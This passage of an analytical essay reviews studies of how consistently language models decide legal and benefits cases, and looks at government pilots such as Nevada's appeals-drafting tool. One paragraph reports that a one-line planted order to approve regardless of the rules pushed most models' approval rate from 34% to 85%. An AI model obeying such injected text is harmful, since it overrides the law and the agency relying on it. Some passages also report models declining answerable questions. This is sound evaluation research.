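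In the experiment with persuasive stories, the reported flip rate is 43%, although the overall shift is only 0.6 points. With approval rates near 34%, two unrelated decisions would differ about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). The 43% figure may therefore come from comparing responses to different cases, so it is poor evidence that the stories destabilised the models.

The immigration cases are the closest to benefits work. They cover family sponsorship, the deadline for asylum claims, physical presence for naturalisation, registration for temporary protection and wages for skilled workers. The 0.8-point shift is small but statistically distinguishable from zero, and it came mostly from a few combinations of case and model. The naturalisation case shifted by 2.1 points, and Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points across the five cases. The asylum case did not shift, even though its statements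 described torture and persecution.

Chun and Elkins chose these cases partly by leaving out rules with many waivers or with presumptions that an applicant can rebut, since a distressing story can be material under such rules. That was sensible for an experiment on irrelevant emotion, but it means the result does not extend to "good cause", which is this kind of exception in the missed-shift statute.

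The models were far less resistant to a planted command than to hardship stories. When Chun and Elkins inserted a one-line order to approve regardless of the rules, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. So the other seven models' steadiness against hardship stories did not come from a general refusal to depart from the rules.

### When sympathy is legally relevant

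Ignoring hardship is correct only where the law makes it irrelevant. Two sets of experiments suggest that models told to apply the law may ignore hardship more thoroughly than human judges do.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a war crimes case from an earlier experiment with professional judges and law students. The defendant was sympathetic in some versions of the case and unsympathetic in others. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o did respond strongly to precedent. The students behaved much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

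*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, describes another experiment, in which models and judges decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while the judges reached different outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner did not conclude that the models were better judges, because law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them on the bench.

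*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handle conflicts between rules and fairness with how laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, do so. It reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the individual case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models' decisions also varied much less than people's.

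As in Chun and Elkins, models instructed to apply the law gave little weight to sympathetic circumstances. The two studies differ on whether that is desirable. Chun and Elkins chose cases in which the rules left no room for sympathy, so ignoring it was always right. Katz and Zamir studied conflicts in which many people think a decision-maker should consider fairness, so they cannot score either answer as an error, but they can show that the models treated the question as all or nothing.

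The wording of an agency's instruction to the model could affect decisions more than anything a claimant writes. A model instructed to apply the statute strictly might treat a possible good cause, such as a night in hospital with a sick child, as a plea for sympathy, while one instructed to be fair might excuse a claimant whom the statute excludes. Katz and Zamir did not test unemployment law, so this is only a risk that an agency should check, and a low flip rate would not rule it out.

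### Public opinion in wage disputes

A study of Chinese wage disputes seems at first to contradict the findings on emotional stories. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues asked five models to set compensation in 10,000 real cases and compared the results with the courts' awards. They then repeated the test with public opinion data from the video platform Douyin, such as the number of comments on a labour topic and the share that were negative.

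Without public opinion in the prompt, all five models awarded more than the courts on average, and adding it increased the excess. The excess rose from 40% to 48% of the court's award for DeepSeek V2.5, and from 85% to 287% for farui-plus. The other three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and their increases fell between those two.

The results behind these averages are erratic. Farui-plus's excess grew from 37% to 1,568% for workers in elementary occupations but shrank from 416% to 66% for service and sales workers. Each excess is a proportion of the court award, so a few cases with very small awards can dominate the average.

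The larger problem is that Xie and colleagues changed two things at once. Their first prompt instructed the model to decide strictly under labour law. In the second, they replaced the original judicial context with figures on public opinion. The awards may have grown because the models responded to public anger, because they no longer had the same legal instructions, or for both reasons. A fair test would keep the instructions and add neutral statistics of the same length to half of the files.

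The study is therefore evidence that a model may produce very different awards when the prompt presents public opinion as something to use. This fits Katz and Zamir's finding that models largely follow whichever consideration the instructions name. The study does not show that a stray mention of public anger in a claimant's letter would change a decision, partly because an award can change by any amount, while a decision to grant or deny changes only if the influence is strong enough to reverse it.

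### Certifying disability

Polish disability boards decide benefit claims under an open standard, which resembles "good cause" more closely than a credit score does. A board has to decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because their ability to live independently is greatly reduced. Assessors have to interpret the phrase "basic life needs" in the regulations.

In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cases described people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. In some, the researchers either spread the person's difficulties evenly through the description or concentrated them near the beginning. In others,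 they attached a photograph of the person looking distressed, neutral or happy.

Neither change had a significant effect on the models or the experts. But each model decided only ten cases, in two versions and three runs, compared with 720 trials for each model and prompt in the Polish criminal experiment. The changes may also have been too subtle, since moving some difficulties towards the start of a report is a milder change than placing all the incriminating evidence at the end. The result shows that open standards do not always make models sensitive to presentation, but it does not rule out small effects.

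Wodziński and colleagues did find what they call another kind of inconsistency. The models and experts also rated each person's functioning on a five-point scale, and these ratings had no significant relationship with the number of people they judged to need care, although one would expect lower functioning to go with more care.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the comparison seems to use each assessor's total number of care decisions. It may show only that assessors who gave lower ratings overall did not approve more care overall. An assessor could still have approved care for the people with the lowest ratings. Poor functioning also differs from needing care, since a child with severe dyslexia may function badly at school without needing constant care at home.

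Physicians and psychologists rated functioning at similar levels, yet physicians approved care in 3.7 cases on average and psychologists in 5.4. In interviews, most physicians described basic life needs as physical functioning and self-care, such as eating, dressing and moving around, while most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs. The models approved care in 3.6 cases on average, and most of them defined basic life needs much as the physicians did.

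A model can reach the same decision when a case description is reordered and still apply one contestable reading of the standard to everyone. If an agency adopted such a model, people with communication difficulties might consistently lose support because of that reading.

### Why the findings conflict

The results conflict partly because the experimenters measured different things. A ten-point rating can show a shift of 0.4 that would leave almost every yes-or-no decision unchanged. The order effect in GPT-5.2 and the near-zero result for emotional statements are therefore compatible, and they also concern different changes to the text.

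Model generation has the most direct support as an explanation for the size of order effects. On the same cases and instructions, the effect was nearly three-quarters smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The null result with newer models in the disability study fits this trend. Still, the comparison covers only two models from one company, and model age does not explain the findings on emotion. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in Posner and Saran's experiment. Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, showed no average shift in Chun and Elkins's main experiment but did in the immigration cases.

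A model does not seem to need a label marking text as irrelevant in order to disregard it. Removing the label, the instruction and the rules against hardship stories produced shifts of at most 2.4 points, none statistically distinguishable from zero. This finding applies only to text in its own field. In testimony, one sentence may contain both a material fact and an appeal for sympathy, as with the claimant's "terrible night". The instructions probably matter more when they tell a model to use the extra material, as they may have done in the wage disputes.

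It is less clear whether decisions become more sensitive when the facts lie close to a legal threshold. Every model approved the loan for the applicant whose credit score of 680 exactly met the limit, with or without the emotional statement. Because the approval rate was already 100%, this test could not have detected a plea that helped the applicant. The applicant with a score of 672 is more useful, because the plea could have led a model to approve the loan wrongly, but the shift was only 0.4 points. A score close to the limit does not make the answer uncertain for a model that can compare two numbers. This differs from uncertainty in the model's own choice. In the studies of repeated runs, decisions changed mainly where the model's probabilities were nearly even.

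The remaining explanation is the difference between rules and standards. A rule would give a model a definite test to check, whereas a standard would let incidental features of the text influence how it weighs the facts. The results across studies tentatively support this. Emotional statements made almost no difference to decisions about credit scores and oxygen levels, and the largest estimated shift in any of Chun and Elkins's experiments, 8.2 points, occurred when models judged whether coursework showed "substantial progress". The order effects appeared when models had to weigh conflicting evidence of guilt. Changes in writing style also flipped some decisions on Priest's consumer complaints, where no statute fixed the remedy.

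But the direct evidence is thin. The interval around the 8.2-point shift includes zero. The shift was the largest result among many comparisons, and much of it came from two models, Llama-3-8B (50 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (37 points). Chun and Elkins treat it as a hypothesis for a later experiment. The disability study found no effect of presentation under a standard at least as open. The data do not establish the rule-or-standard explanation, although it is plausible and fits more of the results than closeness to a threshold does.

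A better test would keep the case and the irrelevant detail fixed and change only the legal condition. In the missed-shift case, an experimenter could add a paragraph about overdue rent to half of the files. Some models would decide whether the claimant gave "no notice before the shift began", and others whether the claimant gave "no reasonable notice". Rent is irrelevant to both. If it changed decisions only under the second wording, the difference would be due to the standard. The facts would have to be doubtful enough that approvals could rise or fall, and the experiment would need many responses. Chun and Elkins collected 320 responses on "substantial progress" and got a margin of error of about 10 points, so reducing it to 3 points would take roughly ten times as many.

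## Changes that ought to alter the decision

A model that denied every claim would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is only valuable if the model also changes its decision when relevant facts change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure of stability has the same limit, since a model that always produced generic text would get a perfect score.

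Sensitivity to material facts is the probability that a model gives the correct new decision when a change to a material fact alters the decision that is due. The model should also have decided the original case correctly. Otherwise, a model that granted every claim would pass whenever the change favoured the claimant.

If the claimant in the missed-shift case had telephoned at 5.50 a.m. instead of 9.10, the employer could no longer prove that the claimant gave no notice before the shift, so the agency would have to pay. The table compares three invented models.

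| Model | Version A (denial due) | Version B (denial due) | Version A with a call at 5.50 (grant due) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies every claim | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Grants if the text says the claimant rang | Denied | Granted | Granted |
| Applies the statute | Denied | Denied | Granted |

Both comparisons are needed to identify the model that applies the statute. Comparing only versions A and B would also approve the model that denies everyone, and changing only the time of the call would also approve the model that looks for a mention of ringing. Priest's edits to the complaints and Chun and Elkins's altered credit scores were positive controls of this kind.

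Testing a model only on changes that should alter its answer can be misleading. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which articles of Chinese criminal law applied to a case. When they changed a material fact, its answer changed about 74% of the time, which by itself would suggest reasonable sensitivity. But when they added misleading text that should have made no difference, its answer stayed the same only about 6% of the time. The second test was harsh, because the text was designed to mislead and even one extra article in the answer counted as a change. Even so, a model that changes its answer this readily will often change it when it should, whether or not it has understood why.

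### Files with a missing fact

Some material changes remove a fact, as version E removes the written warning. Afane and colleagues built their Colorado test around missing facts. They wrote 250 questions using the state's statutes and the materials that teach its new adjudicators when they have enough information to decide. The facts settled the answer in 111 questions. The researchers withheld one to four critical facts from the other 139, so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". In one case, a worker was dismissed over drug use at work. The law set five requirements, and the incomplete version left out the facts on one of them.

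Four systems received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. Three were general models, and the fourth was NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with a standard prompt and then with a more cautious one.

| System | Complete files, standard | Incomplete files, standard | Complete files, cautious | Incomplete files, cautious |
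|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |
| NotebookLM | 90 | 8 | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the systems were right on an average of 15% of the incomplete files. They usually decided the claim despite the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Gaps were hardest to notice when the file was nearly complete. Sonnet and NotebookLM were right on only 7% of files that lacked a single fact, while GPT-5.2 was right on 70% of files that lacked four.

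Under the standard prompt, the systems were asked for a "clear determination" and were not told that a file might be inconclusive. The 15% therefore measures what they do when an agency asks for a decision without mentioning possible gaps in the file. Instructions can make a large difference. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two small models received reference material that covered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material reduced these figures to 0% and 6%.

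Afane and colleagues used a much longer cautious prompt, which told the models to check every statutory requirement, assume no unstated facts and answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. GPT-5.2 then flagged 90% of the incomplete files, but its accuracy on complete files fell from 85% to 68% because it answered "inconclusive" on some that it could have decided. The other two models' accuracy on complete files fell little or not at all, but they still missed many gaps. Noticing that nobody has addressed a legal requirement is probably harder than noticing that a reference text doesn't contain an answer.

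Asking GPT-5.2 to reason step by step, with the cautious prompt still in place, counteracted the prompt's effect. Accuracy rose to 87% on complete files and fell to 57% on incomplete ones. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. A model may notice during its reasoning that something is missing but answer anyway. After training on questions with missing premises, one version of Qwen3 noticed the gap in 77.8% of such questions but declined to answer only 63.6% of them.

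Newer models decline to answer more often, though some decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested twelve models on questions about satellite images. Ten reported insufficient evidence in at least 30 of the 36 runs where that was correct. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 36, but also in 39% of runs on image-recognition questions that had an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35 of the 36 and in only 4% of the answerable runs. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, eight models declined between 0% and 63% of questions when the correct option was present. Removing that option raised the rate by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, so how often a model declined depended far more on the model than on whether the question could be answered. Neither test involved law, but an agency cannot assume that a model that often asks for more facts does so in the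 files that lack them.

### Listing the missing evidence first

Afane and colleagues' own method, called SPEC, makes the system look for gaps before it considers the outcome. If *R* is the set of legal requirements and *F* the set of facts in the file, the gaps are

*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*}

The system decides the claim only if *G* contains nothing critical. It works in four steps:

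1. A search program copies the relevant passages of law and guidance in full, without drawing conclusions. A planning model writes instructions for the later steps to suit the case.
2. A model turns the passages into a checklist of statutory requirements, considerations from the guidance and principles from past judgments. It does not yet assess the facts.
3. Another model compares each item with the file. It marks the item "satisfied" and quotes the supporting words, or marks it "unaddressed" and judges whether the gap is critical. Silence does not count as evidence that something did not happen, and conflicting accounts of a decisive fact count as a gap.
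4. A supervising model reviews the checklist and the marks, and can overturn them. If no critical gap remains, the system decides the claim. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what the adjudicator needs to find out.

In the earlier example, the employer cut the worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, citing budget constraints, and the worker quit within a week. The worker qualifies if the cut was unreasonable and they objected to it and did not accept the new terms. The marks below are an illustration, not SPEC's recorded output.

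| Checklist item | Evidence in the file | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The worker objected | None | Unaddressed, critical |
| The worker did not accept the new terms | Quit within a week | Satisfied |
| Economic conditions | The job pays $32 to $38 locally | Satisfied |
| The employer's finances | "Budget constraints", without detail | Unaddressed, critical |
| Whether the cut applied to the whole class of workers | None | Unaddressed, critical |
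| Whether similar workers accepted it | None | Unaddressed, critical |
| Lost overtime or shift pay | The cut was to the basic rate | Not relevant |

The answer is "inconclusive". The adjudicator should ask the worker whether they objected, and ask the employer about its finances, who else took the cut and how they responded. A model that answered "eligible" might be right, since $25 is well below the local rate, but it would have assumed an objection that nobody had mentioned.

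SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct on 89% of both complete and incomplete files. On incomplete files, the same model scored 8% with the standard prompt and 44% with the cautious one. It scored 75% on these files when one model did the listing, checking and reviewing in a single pass, so much of the gain seems to come from the checklist and the rest from dividing the work.

Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice because real files are more often incomplete. They cite *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), in which eight Colorado adjudicators worked through past claims from people who had quit their jobs and sought more facts in 87% of them. The sample was stratified and covered only quits, so the rate for all claims may differ. If 87% of files were incomplete, SPEC would still score 89% overall,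 but GPT-5.2 with the cautious prompt would rise from 80% to 87%, cutting SPEC's lead from nine points to two. SPEC's lead over the other two models would grow. A system that answered "inconclusive" to every claim would also score 87%, so an agency needs to see the results for complete and incomplete files separately.

Even a correct "inconclusive" may be given for the wrong reason. A model could withhold a decision on version E because it wants to know what was wrong with the car. *Thomson* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model must name the facts missing from a legal query. In one item, a goat injures two farmhands, and the query omits who owns the goat and which state's law applies. If *P* is the share of the named facts that really are missing and *R* is now the share of missing facts that the model names, the score is

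*F*₂ = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

The score penalises a model more for overlooking a missing fact than for asking an unnecessary question. A model that names the only missing fact along with two irrelevant ones scores 0.71, while a model that names just one of two missing facts scores 0.56.

The right response to a missing fact also depends on the stage of the case. Colorado's adjudicators make the first determination and can still question both sides. Once a referee closes the record, the burden of proof decides the issue, as it does in version E. Afane and colleagues tested the earlier stage and left the withheld facts out completely. They acknowledge that real files also contain ambiguous statements and disputes about which facts matter.

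### How a gap can become an inconsistency

When a file omits a material fact and the model decides anyway, it has in effect assumed something about that fact, and incidental wording could determine what it assumes. Suppose the employer's form says, "We dismissed the claimant for missing the shift of 14 June," and the claimant's says, "They sacked me over one missed shift." Neither mentions a warning, so in both cases the model should ask whether there was one. If it doesn't, it might take the employer's sentence to mean that the employer had followed its usual procedure, including a warning, and deny the claim. It might take the claimant's to mean that there had been no earlier trouble, and grant it.

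Such gaps are probably common. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers often leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. For example, a claimant who has never read the statute has no reason to write "I never received a warning."

The evidence that wording influences these assumptions is indirect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the forum posts most open to interpretation were also the most sensitive to editing. An edit changed a model's verdict with a predicted probability of 15% to 25% when its verdicts on the unchanged post were nearly unanimous, and 35% to 55% when they were more divided. A missing fact could leave a benefits case similarly open to interpretation. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions in law and other fields, keeping the facts fixed while adding a slanted premise or phrasing. High accuracy on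 each phrasing did not guarantee consistent answers across phrasings.

Leaving instructions unstated has a comparable effect. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but that prompts with unstated requirements were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. None of these studies tested the idea directly by removing a material fact from a benefits file and then rewording the rest. An experimenter could do this with version E, allowing "more facts needed" as an answer and counting how often each wording led to a grant, a denial or a question.

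SPEC should reduce this kind of inconsistency if it reliably finds the gap, but Afane and colleagues did not measure whether it gives the same answer when a file is reworded. Its planning model writes new instructions for each case, so a rewording could change them. Fixed instructions would remove that risk, but they lowered accuracy on incomplete files from 89% to 83%.

### Exceptions to exceptions

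A model can also have every fact it needs and still apply the law wrongly. Many statutes state a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) assigns depth 0 to a rule without exceptions, depth 1 to a rule with an exception, and depth 2 when that exception has its own exception. The missed-shift statute has depth 2 because good cause overrides the exception for a repeated absence without notice.

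In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 scenarios with such rules. All three are affiliated with Aethis, which develops a competing rule engine, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models fail. However, they published their scenarios and results, including ones that weaken their case. The scenarios covered two requirements for British citizenship, an insurance policy and an invented law on spacecraft crews. Each model received the full rules and the facts as labelled values, so it did not have to extract the facts from prose.

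Under the spacecraft law, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (*D*). A person therefore satisfies this part of the law if

*A* ∨ (*B* ∧ ¬*C*) ∨ *D*

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails *A* and *B* but qualifies under *D*. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer every time. Opus also rejected a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who was applying for an orbital mission. That person had lost the age exemption but did not need it, because they met the basic requirement.

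Opus decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran the other seven ten more times each, and Opus gave no correct answers in those 70 trials. If each trial had the same independent chance of success, that chance was below about 4.2% with 95% confidence. Resubmitting these files would have shown perfect repeatability. All seven errors rejected an eligible person, and in the March tests no model approved an ineligible one. People who failed the standard test and relied on an exemption were the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

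The 61 out of 68 is not an estimate of how often models err on ordinary statutes, because Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed. The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship requirements, which were less deeply nested. GPT-5.4 also passed the whole spacecraft set.

A prompt that told Opus to evaluate each exemption independently reduced its wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals, lowering its score to 44 out of 68. Opus approved some people with 499 hours, one short of the requirement. The cautious prompt in Colorado also targeted one kind of error and produced more of another.

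Many of the failures had disappeared by April 2026. Opus 4.6, tested under the same name and with the same prompt, now got 67 of the 68 scenarios right, and its successor, Opus 4.7, got all of them right. GPT-5.4 no longer made its two earlier errors on the insurance policy. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, dropping from 62 correct to 60.

Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. Opus 4.7 decided 18 correctly, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on its default setting each decided 19. All three approved the same claim that the policy excluded, so the errors no longer all went against the claimant. GPT-5.4 had answered without extended reasoning on its default setting, and it got all 20 right when Simpson and colleagues set it to a low level of reasoning.

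## Government pilots that draft decisions and the official who signs

Most of the experiments described so far tested models working alone. In a benefits agency, an official usually checks a model's output before it affects anyone, and agencies present that official's signature as the main safeguard against bad decisions. The official can catch some mistakes, but inconsistency is harder to catch because the official reads one draft and never sees what the model would have written about an equivalent file.

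The Nevada Department of Employment, Training & Rehabilitation (DETR) is a useful case to examine because its tool drafts the whole decision.

### The Nevada pilot

DETR began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty. Christopher Sewell had become DETR's director that year, when more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. Carl Stanfield, the agency's head of information technology, argued that hiring alone would not clear the backlog because referees need specialised knowledge of the law.

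The main attraction was speed. In mid-2024 Stanfield said that an employee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write it up, while the model could produce a ruling within five minutes (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). That August the state's Board of Examiners approved a $1 million contract. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the system as the first of its kind in the country and reported that Nevada planned to launch it within several months.

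The tool was less accurate than DETR wanted, and Sewell admitted that teaching it to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that DETR would start using the tool within weeks. The total price had reached $2.6 million, and the agency had spent about $1.1 million of that. By September 2026, DETR had begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026).

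Other accounts give an earlier start. The Nevada Independent wrote in 2025 that DETR had begun using the program in 2024, and Route Fifty wrote in May 2025 that it was already making the process four times faster. These accounts may refer to trials, in which case the gains DETR reported in 2025 did not come from routine use on live appeals.

The tool also cannot have cleared most of the backlog, although Route Fifty reported that it did. According to Sewell's figures, the queue had already fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, a month after the Board approved the contract.

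### From the hearing to the signature

DETR holds its hearings over Zoom and sends the transcript and the documents in evidence to the model. A search program adds passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals. The model then writes a recommended decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, and includes its analysis.

The referee checks the findings and the cited law. A referee who agrees signs the document and issues it. One who disagrees revises it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

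Incidental wording reaches the model through the transcript. It may also affect which earlier appeals the search program finds, so even when two claimants have the same facts, the model could compare them to different appeals.

The system may also change over time. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, Nevada DETR says that referees' decisions and feedback will refine the tool. That could correct repeated mistakes, but if referees sign nearly everything, most of the feedback will confirm what the model already does.

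### What DETR tested

Before it agreed to the contract, DETR ran dozens of tests on transcripts from appeals of varying complexity. It later checked whether the tool decided old appeals correctly. The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct. The state wants the true rate to be a little higher.

The tests showed that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and that it did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said DETR had fixed both faults.

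If the tool misses a document, the model can end up deciding a different case from the one submitted. In the missed-shift case, the employer would probably submit the written warning of 5 March as an exhibit. If the tool failed to read it, the model would in effect be deciding version E. Its draft would recommend paying the claim, and the reasoning would look sound to anyone who did not know about the warning.

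The 90% clause applies to one version of each file. If the tool were right on 90% of the originals and 90% of a reworded set, up to a fifth of its decisions could differ between the two sets. Neither the press accounts nor DETR's award entry describes a test with reworded files, gives the success rate the tool achieved, or explains how staff marked a draft that reached the right outcome for a wrong reason.

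DETR's award entry nevertheless lists "Case Consistency & Equity" as "Significantly Improved", but it gives no figures, and the only outside evidence it mentions concerns timeliness. The claim is plausible, since one model may well apply the law more uniformly than a group of referees. The agency could check it using the appeals it already has. If staff reworded each file once and confirmed that the material facts were unchanged, they could compare the drafts from both versions with the same expected decision.

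### Objections in Nevada

Legislators have objected mainly to the lack of consent and oversight. State senator Dina Neal argues that Nevada is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge, because claimants do not have to agree before their appeal goes through the tool. Senator Skip Daly doubts that the tool will save much time if people still have to review its work, and he expects reviewers to grow comfortable relying on it. AFSCME Local 4041, a state workers' union, says that AI should never replace its members' judgement.

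Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent. Son considered Google's platform secure but worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much and that the model might be biased or present invented information as fact.

Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernisation of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the U.S. Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that the tool could be worthwhile if claimants get paid faster and referees have time to review cases thoroughly. She thinks an agency should use such a tool only after establishing that it is at least as good as a human.

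In August 2026 a legislative committee approved Neal's request for a bill on government use of AI. The bill, which the legislature will take up in its 2027 session, would require transparency and seek to prevent bias in automated decisions. Neal, who wants an audit, told Nevada Current that nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where officials had deferred to it too readily. An audit that tests only for bias against particular groups could miss the kind of arbitrariness that Priest found.

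DETR's own monitoring may have the same gap. According to Stanfield, a governance committee would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch to look for bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A draft can be free of both and still differ from the draft for an equivalent file.

### Tools that prepare the file

Other agencies use models earlier, before anyone decides the claim. Utah's unemployment programme has a conversational tool that questions claimants and gives its adjudicators case summaries, timelines and relevant law. The vendor's press release, Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), does not mention drafting decisions and contains no accuracy figures. A Utah official quoted in it hopes the tool will reduce follow-up calls to claimants.

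Questioning claimants could fill the kind of gap that caused model errors in Afane and colleagues' Colorado benchmark. A tool could ask the claimant in version E whether the employer had ever given a warning. However, if the tool chose its questions based on how claimants described their cases, two claimants with the same facts could end up with different files before an adjudicator had read anything.

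Route Fifty also lists New Hampshire and Los Angeles among the jurisdictions turning to AI to help with benefit approvals.

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses one tool to summarise interview transcripts and another to find and summarise policy information about countries. Neither tool drafts decisions. The department published the results of two pilots in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Participants in the transcript pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, according to the Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question. In *Asylum*, the minister Norris (2026) put the average saving at 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%, which implies an average of about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without.

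During the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy and removed about 9% as too flawed, according to accounts of the evaluation. The tool went into general use in April 2026, and Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The investigation also found that claimants are not told about the tool.

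Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the department checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. That is 22%, more than twice the pilot's figure, although the two checks may have used different criteria and the sample may not have been random. Illingworth also reconstructed the unpublished prompt, sat a mock interview and ran the prompt 100 times to show how the summary varied. The official prompt might behave differently, but the Home Office could run the same repeatability test on it.

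In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. A legal opinion covered by EIN, an immigration law information service, questions how reassuring this is, arguing that both tools write new text for the decision-maker instead of just indexing the record.

British immigration judges use a model for work closer to drafting. They have approval to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. It can list the disputed issues and use them to fill in a decision template, but the judges' instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. The courts service describes it as mainly a way to transcribe decisions that judges dictate. Judges can also use it to check whether a decision omits anything raised in the evidence or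 submissions.

If judges follow those instructions, they decide the outcome themselves and use the model to help write it up. Nevada's tool recommends an outcome first, and the referee then decides whether to depart from it.

### What a referee can catch

If the model overlooks the written warning in version B of the missed-shift case and drafts a grant, a referee who heard the employer testify about that warning has a good chance of noticing the error. Stanfield makes this fair point in defence of Nevada's design. A reviewer who had seen only the draft could not notice the omission.

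Suppose the draft mentions the warning but grants benefits because the car breakdown was good cause for not calling. The referee may find this generous but defensible, and sign. If the model had worked from version A and drafted a denial, the same referee might have signed that too. Neither signature would be careless, since both drafts could be as soundly reasoned as the contradictory answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected. But the claimant's benefits would have depended on how the case was worded.

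A simple calculation shows how much review can help. Let *f* be the model's flip rate, and suppose that whenever two equivalent files receive different drafts, exactly one draft is wrong. If a referee corrects a wrong draft with probability *c* and never changes a right one, then

flip rate after review = *f*(1 − *c*)

With *f* = 6% and *c* = 50%, review reduces the flip rate to 3% if the law allows only one answer. Where a standard such as good cause allows two defensible decisions, the referee may see nothing to correct in either draft, and the flip rate stays at 6%.

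Referees could still make such decisions more consistent if they reached their own view before reading the draft and kept to it, but they would lose some of the time the tool is meant to save. A second reviewer would help less than one might expect. Two state workers take part in Nevada's process, but if both read the same draft, neither sees the draft for an equivalent case.

### Review time and promised savings

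Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that DETR would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". Michele Evermore, a former official at the U.S. Department of Labor, also worried about referees who only have to tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog.

DETR's estimates of the review time have varied. In May 2025 Stanfield told Route Fifty that the model took two minutes and the referee another three to five. By March 2026 an agency spokesperson said the review took 10 to 30 minutes.

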